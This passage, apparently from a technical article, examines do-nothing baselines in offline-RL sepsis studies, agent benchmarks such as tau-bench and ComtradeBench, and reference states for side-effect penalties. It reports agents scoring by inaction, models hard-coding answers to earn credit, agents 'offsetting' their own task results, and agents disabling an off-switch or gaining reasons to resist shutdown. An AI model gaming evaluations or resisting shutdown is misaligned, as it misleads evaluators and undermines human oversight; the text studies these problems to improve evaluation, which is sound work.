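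The test works only with independent evidence that the null policy is harmful. Komorowski and colleagues point out that knowing when not to give a drug is one of the hardest things to learn in medicine, and that doctors often give too much fluid. A high score for withholding fluids from mildly ill patients could therefore be correct. Evaluators can make the test more informative by running it on patients who clearly need treatment. In the invented example, 80% of the untreated severe patients died, compared with 41% of all severe patients, so the apparent advantage of not treating disappears within that group.

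The null policy also has to go through the same processing as the agent. Sun and Tang, for instance, blend each learned policy with the doctors' behaviour, giving the doctors' probabilities a weight of 10%, so that fewer patients receive a weight of zero. If an evaluator blended the agent this way but not the null policy, the two estimates would rest on different groups of patients for a reason unrelated to treatment. (A blended null policy does sometimes treat, so its score is no longer a pure estimate of inaction.)

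### When the null policy scores badly

A sound estimator should give never treating a low score, but an unsound one can do so too. In intensive care, doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that the records do not label these decisions, and cites studies in which the share of deceased patients who had life support withdrawn ranged from 0% to 84%. These patients make withholding treatment look deadlier than it is. They could offset some of the bias from healthy untreated patients and give never treating a believable score by accident.

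An estimator can also be accurate for the null policy but not for the agent's policy. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) reproduced the AI Clinician and examined a state in which most of the patients' measurements were close to normal. The doctors' most common choice was a little fluid and no vasopressors, and 148 of the 161 patients who received this survived. The agent recommended large doses of both. Only six patients had received that treatment, and all six survived.

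The agent treated six survivors out of six as better than 148 out of 161. But if the large doses had no effect and the survival rate stayed at 92%, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Testing the null policy would not reveal this error, because the error concerns a rare aggressive treatment. This was not an isolated case, since in the 100 states where the agent's choice was rarest, doctors had made that choice about six times per state on average.

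Matching the doctors' results is no better as a validation of the model. Komorowski and colleagues simulated the doctors' policy in their model and predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. The records contain many examples of what doctors do, so the match is weak evidence of the model's accuracy for policies that differ from theirs.

*Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) illustrates how difficult it is to interpret a plausible ranking. It compares three simple policies for intravenous fluids in 500 MIMIC-III stays. Records may misstate what patients received, for example because a nurse charted a dose late, so the paper's estimator, LURE, uses the patient's next state as extra evidence of the actual treatment. The outcome is a discounted total of organ-failure scores, so lower is better. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

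| Policy | Standard estimator | LURE |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluids | 66.29 (63.78 to 68.79) | 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) |
| Give fluids if the organ-failure score is at least 3 | 66.91 (64.27 to 69.55) | 65.92 (64.30 to 67.53) |
| Never give fluids | 67.15 (62.42 to 71.88) | 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22) |

The standard estimator cannot distinguish between the three policies. Unlike in the zero-drug result, the null policy does not look good here, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it is bad. LURE ranks the no-fluids policy last, as most doctors would expect.

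It also ranks giving fluids at every step first, which is harder to accept, since Gottesman and colleagues warn that excess fluid can damage organs. LURE still needs coverage and a recorded state that captures how ill each patient is. The study also includes only stays with complete data for 20 decision stages, which leaves out patients who recovered or died quickly. The low score for never giving fluids is encouraging, but it does not show whether the other two scores are right.

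### Why standard care is the usual reference

Clinical researchers normally compare an agent with standard care, the default policy in a hospital, because withholding treatment is not realistic for patients in septic shock. Guidelines call for giving these patients vasopressors.

The value of standard care is also easier to estimate. The doctors' policy produced the records, so every patient has a weight of 1 and the average recorded outcome estimates that policy's value directly. The estimate of the agent's value remains uncertain, even with a reliable baseline.

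Recent studies follow this convention in different ways. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimates the difference in value between AI-recommended treatments and the prescribing doctors' policy, overall and by case complexity. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of a study on when to start the drug vasopressin, describes a comparison with a policy trained to copy doctors. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses both a clinician policy and a random one. The random policy scored −8.27, far below all the others, but as in the tank example, random actions are easy to beat.

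*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes measures of how often its agent agrees with doctors, since the agent can't be tried on live patients. An agent that copied doctors perfectly would get the best possible score on these measures without improving care.

Sun and Tang compare learned policies with standard care in a study covering 18,377 stays. Survival earns 100 points, so the doctors' score of 94.09 is roughly their patients' survival rate. During model selection, policies with very small effective sample sizes had estimated values close to 100, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size grew. Picking the highest estimate would therefore have favoured policies supported by only a few patients. Sun and Tang instead set minimum effective sample sizes, from 40 to 300 depending on the length of the time step and the training method, and chose the best policy above each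 minimum.

These limits applied to the validation data, and some of the chosen policies fell below them on the test data. One scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.19. Sun and Tang also used fitted-Q evaluation, which learns to predict returns instead of reweighting patients. Another policy scored 96.44 by weighting and 93.13 by fitted-Q evaluation, so it beat the doctors only on the first estimate. A policy with a larger effective sample size, about 48, scored 95.82, but its 95% interval (93.47 to 97.90) included the doctors' score.

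The main results do not include a zero-drug policy. Adding one would require no new data and would show whether it still appears to outperform the doctors despite these safeguards.

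## Checking whether a benchmark rewards inaction

The do-nothing policy can test both estimators and benchmarks. Its score on a benchmark is the *passive floor*, the score any agent gets by staying idle, without any skill. A high floor can accurately reflect the system, as with the tank, which needs no intervention in calm weather. It is a flaw if the benchmark is meant to measure a skill that an idle agent has not shown, such as walking or applying an airline's refund rules.

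### A robot that scores 1,000 by lying still

Many simulated control tasks pay a fixed reward for every step the system survives. In Ant, a standard task in the open-source Gymnasium library, the agent has to make a four-legged robot walk forwards by setting eight motor torques between −1 and 1. Apart from a small penalty for contact forces, the published reward per step in version 5 is:

r = 1 + v − 0.5 × (a₁² + … + a₈²)

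Here v is the robot's forward speed in metres per second and a₁ to a₈ are the torques. The first term is the survival reward, which the robot earns while the centre of its body is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the floor. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

If every torque is zero, the robot stays in place and incurs no torque penalty, so it earns 1 point per step. Its legs may give way, but its body is a sphere with a radius of 0.25 metres, so the centre stays above 0.2 metres even when the body rests on the floor. The run therefore lasts all 1,000 steps, so the do-nothing baseline is about 1,000 points. The contact penalty could reduce this by about 40 points at most.

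The same formula gives the score of a random policy. A torque drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the penalty averages 0.5 × 8/3 ≈ 1.33 per step. This exceeds the survival reward of 1, so a full run scores about −333. A robot that walks at 0.5 metres per second with torques of ±0.5 gets 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 per step, or 500 points in total. That is over 800 points more than the random policy, but half the 1,000 points a robot gets for lying still.

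The floor depends on the system as well as the reward. Gymnasium's one-legged Hopper also earns 1 point per step for staying upright, but it soon falls over without torque, so its floor is low.

Test scenarios without disturbances similarly raise the do-nothing policy's score. If every tank scenario had been calm, the do-nothing policy would have scored 100, and the test could not have shown whether any agent can handle a storm.

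### How an empty record passes tau-bench

Tests of language-model agents can have the same fault. In these agents, a language model carries out a task by calling software tools. The benchmark tau-bench gives the agent the job of a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop, with a written policy to follow and a simulated customer to talk to. It scores each task as follows:

1. The test starts with a fresh copy of the company's database.
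2. The agent talks to the customer and can read or change the database.
3. The scorer compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.
4. In some tasks, the scorer also checks whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task doesn't require the agent to output any particular text. An agent that returns immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without reading the request.

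This do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model when tau-bench appeared, passed about 35% of the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent looks even better on consistency, which tau-bench measures as the share of tasks an agent passes in all of several attempts. That share usually falls as the number of attempts rises, but the do-nothing agent behaves identically each time, so its airline score stays at 38%.

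Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that prints the entire database. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, because a few more tasks require only that certain text appear in the reply.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) reported that an empty record passed 5 of the 115 retail test tasks, or 4.3%. It is unclear why this differs from the earlier 6.0%. Seven of 115 tasks would be 6.1%, so the earlier audit may have used a different set, such as one where 5 of 83 or 30 of 500 tasks passed. If both used the same 115 tasks, their counts differ by only two.

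The 2026 result shows that the original benchmark's retail tasks still had the fault. It does not cover the airline tasks or later versions of tau-bench, so anyone using those should run the empty agent again.

The scorer is otherwise strict. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database change in a recorded conversation that had passed, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer in the required text also scored 0. A scorer can therefore penalize every wrong action in such a test and still give credit for taking no action.

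WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, has the same problem as Tau-bench. The correct answer to some of its tasks is "N/A", and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues report a 4.4% pass rate for the do-nothing agent. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, they credited only GAIA with reporting the results of a trivial agent, and that agent was a search engine, not a do-nothing agent.

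### When restraint and failure look the same

An empty result can come from sound judgement or from a failure. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) give agents simulated medical records for 54,000 people and ask which proteins cause a heart disease. Nineteen of the 20 simulated worlds contain two to six such proteins. The other, a "null world", contains none, so the correct answer there is an empty list.

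An agent might name no proteins because it tested the candidates and rejected them all, or because it ran out of turns. If only the list of named proteins is scored, both cases get the same score.

The distinction matters in this study because breakdowns were common. Across all 20 worlds, 111 of the 540 runs ended without a submission the scorer could read. Devstral Small, one of the smaller models, accounted for 54 of them and usually hit the 30-turn limit.

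Stronger agents also submitted empty answers by accident. Under the instructions, agents could revise a provisional submission, but the software ended the run at the first readable one. Two runs by GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an empty submission before the agent had seen the results of experiments it had ordered. In the null world, where the correct set of proteins is empty, the same submission would have given the right set.

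In every world, including the null one, the instructions also stated that a small number of proteins drive the disease. An agent had to contradict its instructions to conclude that no proteins did, so an empty list is weaker evidence of good judgement.

Other parts of the DrugTargetWorld score distinguish more clearly between admitting uncertainty and giving no answer. For each causal protein, the agent must say whether a drug should inhibit or activate it. A correct answer earns full credit, an explicit "unknown" earns half, and a missing answer earns nothing. Some worlds also contain pairs of proteins that the agent cannot tell apart from the records alone. An agent that names such a pair as unresolved can earn up to 17.5 of 25 points, while one that picks a protein without experimental support earns none.

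An agent can state an answer explicitly without having evidence for it. Margolis and colleagues found that two models hard-coded the same label for every protein and received full credit in runs where that label happened to be right. An agent could just as easily write "unknown" for every protein. On the direction question, this would score no better on average than guessing, because "unknown" earns half credit and guessing has the same expected score.

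### Repairs

The simplest fix is to publish a do-nothing agent's score beside every result. This takes little compute, since the agent needs no training and makes no calls to a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran their full set of checks on three benchmarks in seconds.

The evaluator should publish the do-nothing score itself, because a pass can hide a problem. In the same paper, the summary card gives tau-bench a pass under "null floor", with the note that no credit for well-formed output was observed. The five retail tasks appear only in the supplementary text.

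The evaluator also needs to try more than one kind of inaction, as with the office heater. In ComtradeBench, a benchmark by several of the same researchers, agents must download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. In one experiment, a model that never submitted anything scored 0, but an empty data file with tidy metadata and a well-kept log scored 0.648 out of 1, because the original scorer gave points for format and record-keeping. When Zhang and colleagues compared the submitted records with the true ones instead, the empty file scored 0.

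Agents do submit such files. On one ComtradeBench task, GPT-4o failed in 16 of 30 runs by repeatedly requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. Each time, it did none of the task but submitted a correctly formatted file with no data and a log in which it accurately reported that it could not fetch the records.

#### Requiring evidence of inspection

When inaction is correct, the scorer can require evidence that the agent examined the situation. For the refund request, it could check that the agent opened the booking before refusing and told the customer why. An agent that stops immediately would then fail.

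Inspection should be a condition for passing but should not earn points by itself. For example, ComtradeBench's original scorer rewarded agents for logging a retry whether or not they retrieved any records. An agent could still satisfy this condition by opening the booking, then ignore it and refuse every request. The check can also fail a good agent that found the same information in another way, so it should accept any route that reveals the relevant fact.

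This repair is less useful in control tasks, where the agent receives the state at every step, whether or not it uses that information. A better test is to run the same agent in a similar scenario that needs action. If the tank agent leaves the valve alone in calm weather but opens it in a storm, its restraint depends on the weather. Its perfect score in calm weather is not evidence of good judgement if it never moves the valve in either case.

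#### Rescaling

Rescaling sets the passive score to 0, as in the normalisation described earlier. On the airline tasks, the GPT-4o agent's 35% would become (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5%.

The benchmark in *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) included this repair from the start. Agents have to label millions of items on a limited budget, and some run out of time or money before finishing. The scorer fills each missing answer with an uninformative one, such as a random category or a confidence of 0.5. It then rescales the results so that a file containing only these fillers scores 0 and a perfect file scores 1.

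Rescaling lowered GPT 5.6 Sol's average on the three tasks from 0.29 to 0.061. Its raw scores were 0.184, 0.198 and 0.500. The 0.500 was on the task of detecting AI-written text, where the filler also scores 0.5.

The benchmark also treats a missing answer differently from a deliberate "no answer". In one task, the agent extracts facts such as a product's material from shop listings. About 37% of the questions have no answer in the listing, and the agent has to mark these with a special token. If the agent stops early, the benchmark fills in its missing answers with empty strings, which don't count as the token. But a program that always returned the token would be right on about 37% of all questions, so an evaluator should test that constant answer as another passive policy.

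### Why not remove the tasks that need no action?

Removing every task that an idle agent passes would lower that agent's score to zero, but it would also remove the penalty for needless action. In the tank example, an evaluator who dropped the calm scenarios would report a 10-point gain for an agent that scores lower than the idle agent on the full set.

The airline results show that tasks requiring no change also test language-model agents. Doing nothing would pass 38% of all tasks, while the GPT-4o agent passed 35%, so it failed at least 3 of every 38 tasks that required no change. In many of those failures, the agent probably made a change that the airline's policy did not allow, such as an unjustified refund.

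Tau-bench can catch such mistakes because it compares the whole database with the correct one, although the same comparison also lets an idle agent pass. Zhu and colleagues point out that OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, checks only the parts of the system that matter to the task, so an agent can do unrelated damage and still pass.

A better solution is to keep both kinds of task and score them separately. Suppose 38 of a benchmark's 100 tasks require no change and the other 62 require one. The combined score in the last column is the pass rate on the first kind plus the pass rate on the second, minus 1.

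| Agent | Passed, no change required (38) | Passed, change required (62) | Overall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 38 | 0 | 38% | 0 |
| Always acts | 0 | 38 | 38% | −0.39 |
| Acts selectively | 30 | 50 | 80% | 0.60 |

The first two agents have the same overall score but opposite faults. Subtracting the passive floor of 38% would give both a score of 0, so rescaling alone does not distinguish them. The combined score is never above 0 for an agent that always acts or never acts, regardless of how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

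The evaluator can make the test stricter by writing tasks in pairs. For example, one customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket and another asks for a refund on a refundable one, and the agent earns credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that never acts would score 0, as would one that always gives a refund. Pairs take more work to write, and the two versions must differ only in the fact that determines the correct action, or the agent could tell them apart by some other clue.

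Separate scores also let readers adjust for how often action is needed in practice. If 90% of an airline's refund requests are invalid, the agent that never acts would be right 90% of the time. The selective agent, with pass rates of 79% and 81%, would be right about 79% of the time. The airline would still have to decide whether wrongly refusing a refund is worse than wrongly granting one.

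## Choosing the reference state for measuring side effects

The comparisons so far use scores, which cover only what the reward measures. An agent can therefore get a high score while damaging something the reward leaves out. For instance, the tank agent could keep the water in the safe band by draining the excess into a neighbour's cellar, and its return would still be close to 100. Researchers call such damage a *side effect*.

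Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so researchers compare states instead of scores. They choose a *reference state* and measure how far the actual state lies from it. Many then use this distance as a penalty during training. In the formulation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step:

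r − β × d(actual state, reference state)

Here r is the task reward, d is the distance and β is the penalty weight. Most reference states describe what would have happened without the agent's actions. There are several ways to leave those actions out, and each gives the agent different incentives.

### Four reference states

Suppose the system is in state sₜ, the agent takes an action, and the system moves to sₜ₊₁. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent takes the null action, and Iⁿ(s) the state after n null actions in a row, starting from s. For now, assume that nothing happens at random.

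| Reference | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The system as the agent found it |
| Inaction | Iᵗ⁺¹(s₀) | The system now, had the agent never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | I(sₜ) | The system now, had the agent skipped only its latest action |
| Future inaction | Iⁿ(sₜ) for n = 1, 2, 3, … | The system's future, had the agent stopped just before its latest action |

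For the first three reference states in the table, the evaluator compares the reference with the current state, sₜ₊₁. For future inaction, the evaluator compares the future in the table with Iⁿ⁻¹(sₜ₊₁), the future in which the agent takes its latest action and then stops. When n = 1, this is the same as stepwise inaction. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) treats future inaction as a separate reference, while other researchers describe it as stepwise inaction with "rollouts" (simulated futures).

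### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the choice of reference state with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent's task is to lift the vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks.

The numbers here are invented. An episode lasts 20 steps, and an untouched vase breaks at step 3. The agent earns 5 points for lifting the vase off the belt at step 1. It can then leave the vase on the floor, or put it back at step 2, in which case the vase breaks at step 5. The agent loses 1 point for each step when the vase's condition, intact or broken, differs from the reference. Under future inaction, it loses 1 point for each action that changes whether the vase eventually breaks.

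| Reference | Lifts the vase off and leaves it | Lifts it off, then puts it back | Never touches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 5 | −11 | −18 |
| Inaction | −13 | 3 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Future inaction | 4 | 3 | 0 |

With the starting state as the reference, an agent that never touches the vase loses 18 points for a breakage it did not cause. This penalty does no harm here because saving the vase is the task. But an agent with a different job would have the same reason to stop the belt, even if the belt were carrying a meal to a customer. Stopping the belt would then be *interference*, which means preventing changes that would have happened anyway.

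When the reference is inaction, the agent's best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back so that it breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have been broken from step 3, so the agent loses a point for every step from then on that the vase is intact. Researchers call this plan *offsetting* because the agent undoes the result of its own task to get closer to the reference.

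Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to put the vase back but doesn't discourage the agent from doing so. When the vase falls at step 5, it would also have fallen if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the agent receives no penalty. Stepwise inaction therefore doesn't penalize *delayed effects*, the consequences that appear some time after the action that caused them.

With future inaction as the baseline, the agent's best plan is to leave the vase on the floor, and it loses a point for putting it back. It loses nothing if it never touches the vase, unlike when the baseline is the starting state. It also loses a point for rescuing the vase, so the designer has to keep the penalty small enough that the task is still worth doing.

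### Measuring the distance

The example looks only at the vase. A general measure should notice damage to anything, without a list of objects to protect. Krakovna and colleagues base theirs on *reachability*, R(x; y), which is close to 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

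d = average of max(R(reference; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

A simpler measure would check only whether the agent can return to the reference state, so it couldn't distinguish small damage from large damage. Suppose a robot has to move a box to get past it. Pushing the box aside puts 1 of 10 possible arrangements of the room out of reach, and pushing it into a corner puts 6 out of reach. If the robot can't restore the original arrangement in either case, the simpler measure gives 1 for both, while relative reachability, ignoring travel time, gives 0.1 and 0.6.

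Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, null)|

Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to earn under the i-th auxiliary reward after taking that action. This method, called *attainable utility preservation*, counts gains as well as losses, unlike relative reachability. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not discourage this.

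### Testing the references in gridworlds

Both teams tested their methods in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in each environment and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each combination of reference state and distance measure, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best according to the designer's true preferences. They scaled the results so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired behaviour scored 0.

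In the Sushi environment, a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The Vase environment is the task described above. The table gives results for relative reachability with discounting, which makes states that take longer to reach count for less.

| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Future inaction |
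|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |

The agents with no penalty behaved well most of the time in both environments, so the bad behaviour came mostly from the wrong reference. None of the eight weights fixed it. One version of the inaction penalty, relative reachability without discounting, did avoid offsetting. It penalises only irreversible changes, and lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent had nothing to offset.

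Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each testing for a different fault. None of the versions in the next table pushed a crate into a corner or bumped into a person. They differed on the other three tests: leaving an off-switch alone, saving a vase without putting it back, and not blocking a pallet that was already on its way to a person.

| Reference | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
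| Starting state | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Future inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch test shows how badly stepwise inaction can underestimate a delayed effect. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, although disabling it is worth 250 more than being shut down. Future inaction gives the larger figure, because in that baseline the agent keeps waiting until the shutdown happens.

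These results support the theory, but the boards are tiny and each tests for only one unwanted behavior. The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, since the stepwise agent learned by trial and error while the others planned with a perfect model of the board. The two teams also got different results on their versions of the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty based on the starting state. Turner and colleagues found that their starting-state agent did so only when the penalty weight was above 1, and they used 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight, which may explain the difference.

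### When an agent should undo its own actions

Future inaction looks like the best choice so far, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where it fails. An agent has to go to a shop, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Under future inaction, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. If the measure counts changes in both directions, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it again changes whether the vase would break. The rule that discourages an agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt therefore also discourages it from closing the door.

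Using inaction as the reference gives the agent the right incentive. If the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would be intact, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door behind it.

Whether an agent should offset an effect depends on why it caused that effect. The agent should close the door because it opened it only to get to the shop, but it should leave the vase intact because saving the vase was its goal. None of the four reference states contains information about why the agent caused an effect.

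Krakovna and colleagues propose using inaction as the reference and leaving the distinction to the task reward. The agent would earn its reward for every step the vase is safe, instead of once for lifting it off the belt. In the invented example, a reward of 2 points per step would outweigh the penalty of 1 point per step, so the agent would have no reason to put the vase back.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to preventing offsetting by rewarding the agent for the finished state. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects. Second, some tasks have no finished state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is complete has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest instead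 using a causal graph of the task to let the agent reverse anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. They offer no version of this method for tasks without a clear goal state.

Naiff and Goel suggest a time-based compromise in which the agent commits to a short plan and the reference is inaction from the start of that plan. The agent could then close a door it opened a minute ago but would have no incentive to reverse a change from last year, which people may have come to rely on. The method would still permit undesirable offsetting within the plan and miss effects that appear after the plan ends.

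The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support using inaction as the reference to prevent interference. Their agent earned a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a reference, it took the sushi off the belt in every episode. When the bonus counted only tasks that would also have been possible had the agent done nothing, the interference stopped. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode without increasing side effects in the other environments. However, none of these environments tested for undesirable offsetting, the main weakness of the inaction reference.

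### When doing nothing causes a crash

Three of the four references depend on the null action, which Lindner and colleagues argue is not always safe. In their example, if an agent driving a car on a highway stops steering, the car will probably crash.

Under stepwise or future inaction, that crash becomes the reference at every moment of the drive, which distorts the penalty in two ways. Krakovna et al. (2018) pointed out that an agent on a winding road would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might find letting go of the wheel least disruptive. Steering keeps the car intact when the reference is a wreck, so a measure that counts changes in both directions treats steering as a large impact. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for steering, but any damage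 less serious than a crash would then go unpenalized.

The inaction reference avoids the problem if the car starts parked, since a car that nobody drives stays where it is, but it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested replacing the null action with a better default, such as following the road. In the formulas, I(s) would become the state after one step of that default policy. The reference would then be a car in its lane with the coffee still in the cup, so a spill would count as a side effect and ordinary steering would not.

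Such a default is hard to specify in general. "Follow the road" doesn't cover junctions, stopped lorries or ice. A rule that covered them all would be a fairly complete driving program, and it would be useless to an agent that runs a chemical plant. Lindner and colleagues note that experts can sometimes design a safe policy for a particular task, but that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard the general problem as unsolved. Many of the systems in earlier sections are easier, because a thermostat or a fixed signal plan already controls them tolerably well and could serve as the default.

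In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues question whether the reference has to be safe. They use it to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened by default, so a bad outcome that follows from doing nothing is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. This reasoning works for the sushi and for a vase that someone else put on a belt. It is much less convincing for the car, because the agent is the driver and plainly causes the crash if it lets go of the wheel. The no-agent condition would be fairer, since a person would then be driving, but the evaluator would need a model of that person.

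Penalising side effects can also discourage an agent from helping. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld in which a person is trapped in a large vat and the agent can free them by smashing it. In the basic version, the vat stands on the shortest path to the agent's goal, so an agent with no penalty smashed it to get past, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. Adding only a side-effect penalty cut this to 0.3%. Rewarding the agent for the person's welfare as well raised it to 99.8%.

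Assuming future inaction also causes problems for actions that need a follow-up. If a robot jumps and then does nothing, it can't prepare to land, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that would not happen in practice. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the future with the agent's own policy instead, much like the method described earlier for measuring the effect of a single intervention.

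### Chaotic systems and SafeLife

The reference states described so far can be used only if the evaluator can work out one definite state for comparison. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic system, where runs drift apart after any small change, every action counts as a large impact under the penalty. The agent then stops acting if the penalty has a high weight, but can do real damage if the weight is low.

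Wainwright and Eckersley designed SafeLife to study side effects under these conditions. Its levels use the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in some places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are fragile, and careless agents destroy them. Some levels contain "spawners", which create yellow cells at random.

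To score an agent, the evaluator compares two distributions of states:

1. When the episode ends, let the board run for another 1,000 steps without the agent.
2. Record the share of those steps for which each square holds a given type of cell.
3. Do the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted, starting from the same time.
4. Calculate the *earth-mover distance* between the two maps, which reflects how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other.

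The two maps barely differ if the agent walks through a yellow pattern that soon grows back, but they differ a lot if it destroys a green pattern for good. The method has some background noise on boards with random elements, where two runs without any agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells.

Comparing distributions can miss side effects, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper shows. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. If the agent always saves the vase from the person but breaks it itself in another 10% of cases, the vase still breaks 10% of the time, so a comparison of distributions would find no side effect. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare each run with a do-nothing run that has the same random events,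 as in the paired comparisons described earlier, though they add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Matched runs are therefore better when the evaluator can hold the random events fixed, and distributions are better when chaos makes matched runs diverge.

### Training penalties and final measurements

Wainwright and Eckersley intend their measure only for testing. Running every level a second time without the agent takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. An agent trained on the test measure might also learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general. For training, they tried a penalty based on the starting state, which takes little computation. The table shows its effect on agents that had to remove red patterns, with side effects given as fractions of the largest possible amount.

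| Level | Penalty weight | Task performance | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
| No spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | none present |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

The penalty reduced the damage a little on boards without spawners. On boards with spawners, it raised the disruption of yellow cells from 0.09, which is no more than background noise, to 0.91. This is another case of interference, because the agent kept destroying new cells to restore the starting board.

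*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used one reference to penalise side effects during training and another to measure them afterwards. The training penalty compared each action with the null action, using a single auxiliary reward. After each episode, the researchers compared the green cells with those on a board that had evolved without the agent. On levels with spawners, where the agent had to create patterns, the agent with the null-action penalty earned 111% of the reward of an ordinary PPO agent and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on these levels. On the three tasks without spawners, the starting-state penalty prevented more side effects than the null-action penalty in two cases, but the agent earned less reward in all three. All the agents were tested on the levels they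 had trained on, so the results do not show how well their behaviour carries over to new ones.

The best reference state for a training penalty can differ from the best one for evaluating a finished agent, because only the penalty changes what the agent learns to do. Inaction is a risky reference for training because the agent can learn offsetting. For a finished agent, comparison with inaction directly measures whether the world is different from how it would have been had the agent done nothing. That advantage disappears if developers repeatedly choose between agents by their side-effect scores, since they would then favour agents that offset.

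A final measurement must also exclude the task's intended results, or a rescued vase would count as damage. SafeLife does this by scoring only cells that have no effect on the reward. Because the measurement starts when the episode ends, it can miss harm that the agent caused and then repaired.

The penalty weight needs as much care as the reference state. Turner and colleagues found that their SafeLife agent stopped moving when the weight was too high. An agent that never moves gets a perfect side-effect score in SafeLife, so evaluators have to report task performance alongside that score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a fixed baseline action but adjusts the weight while the agent is running to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

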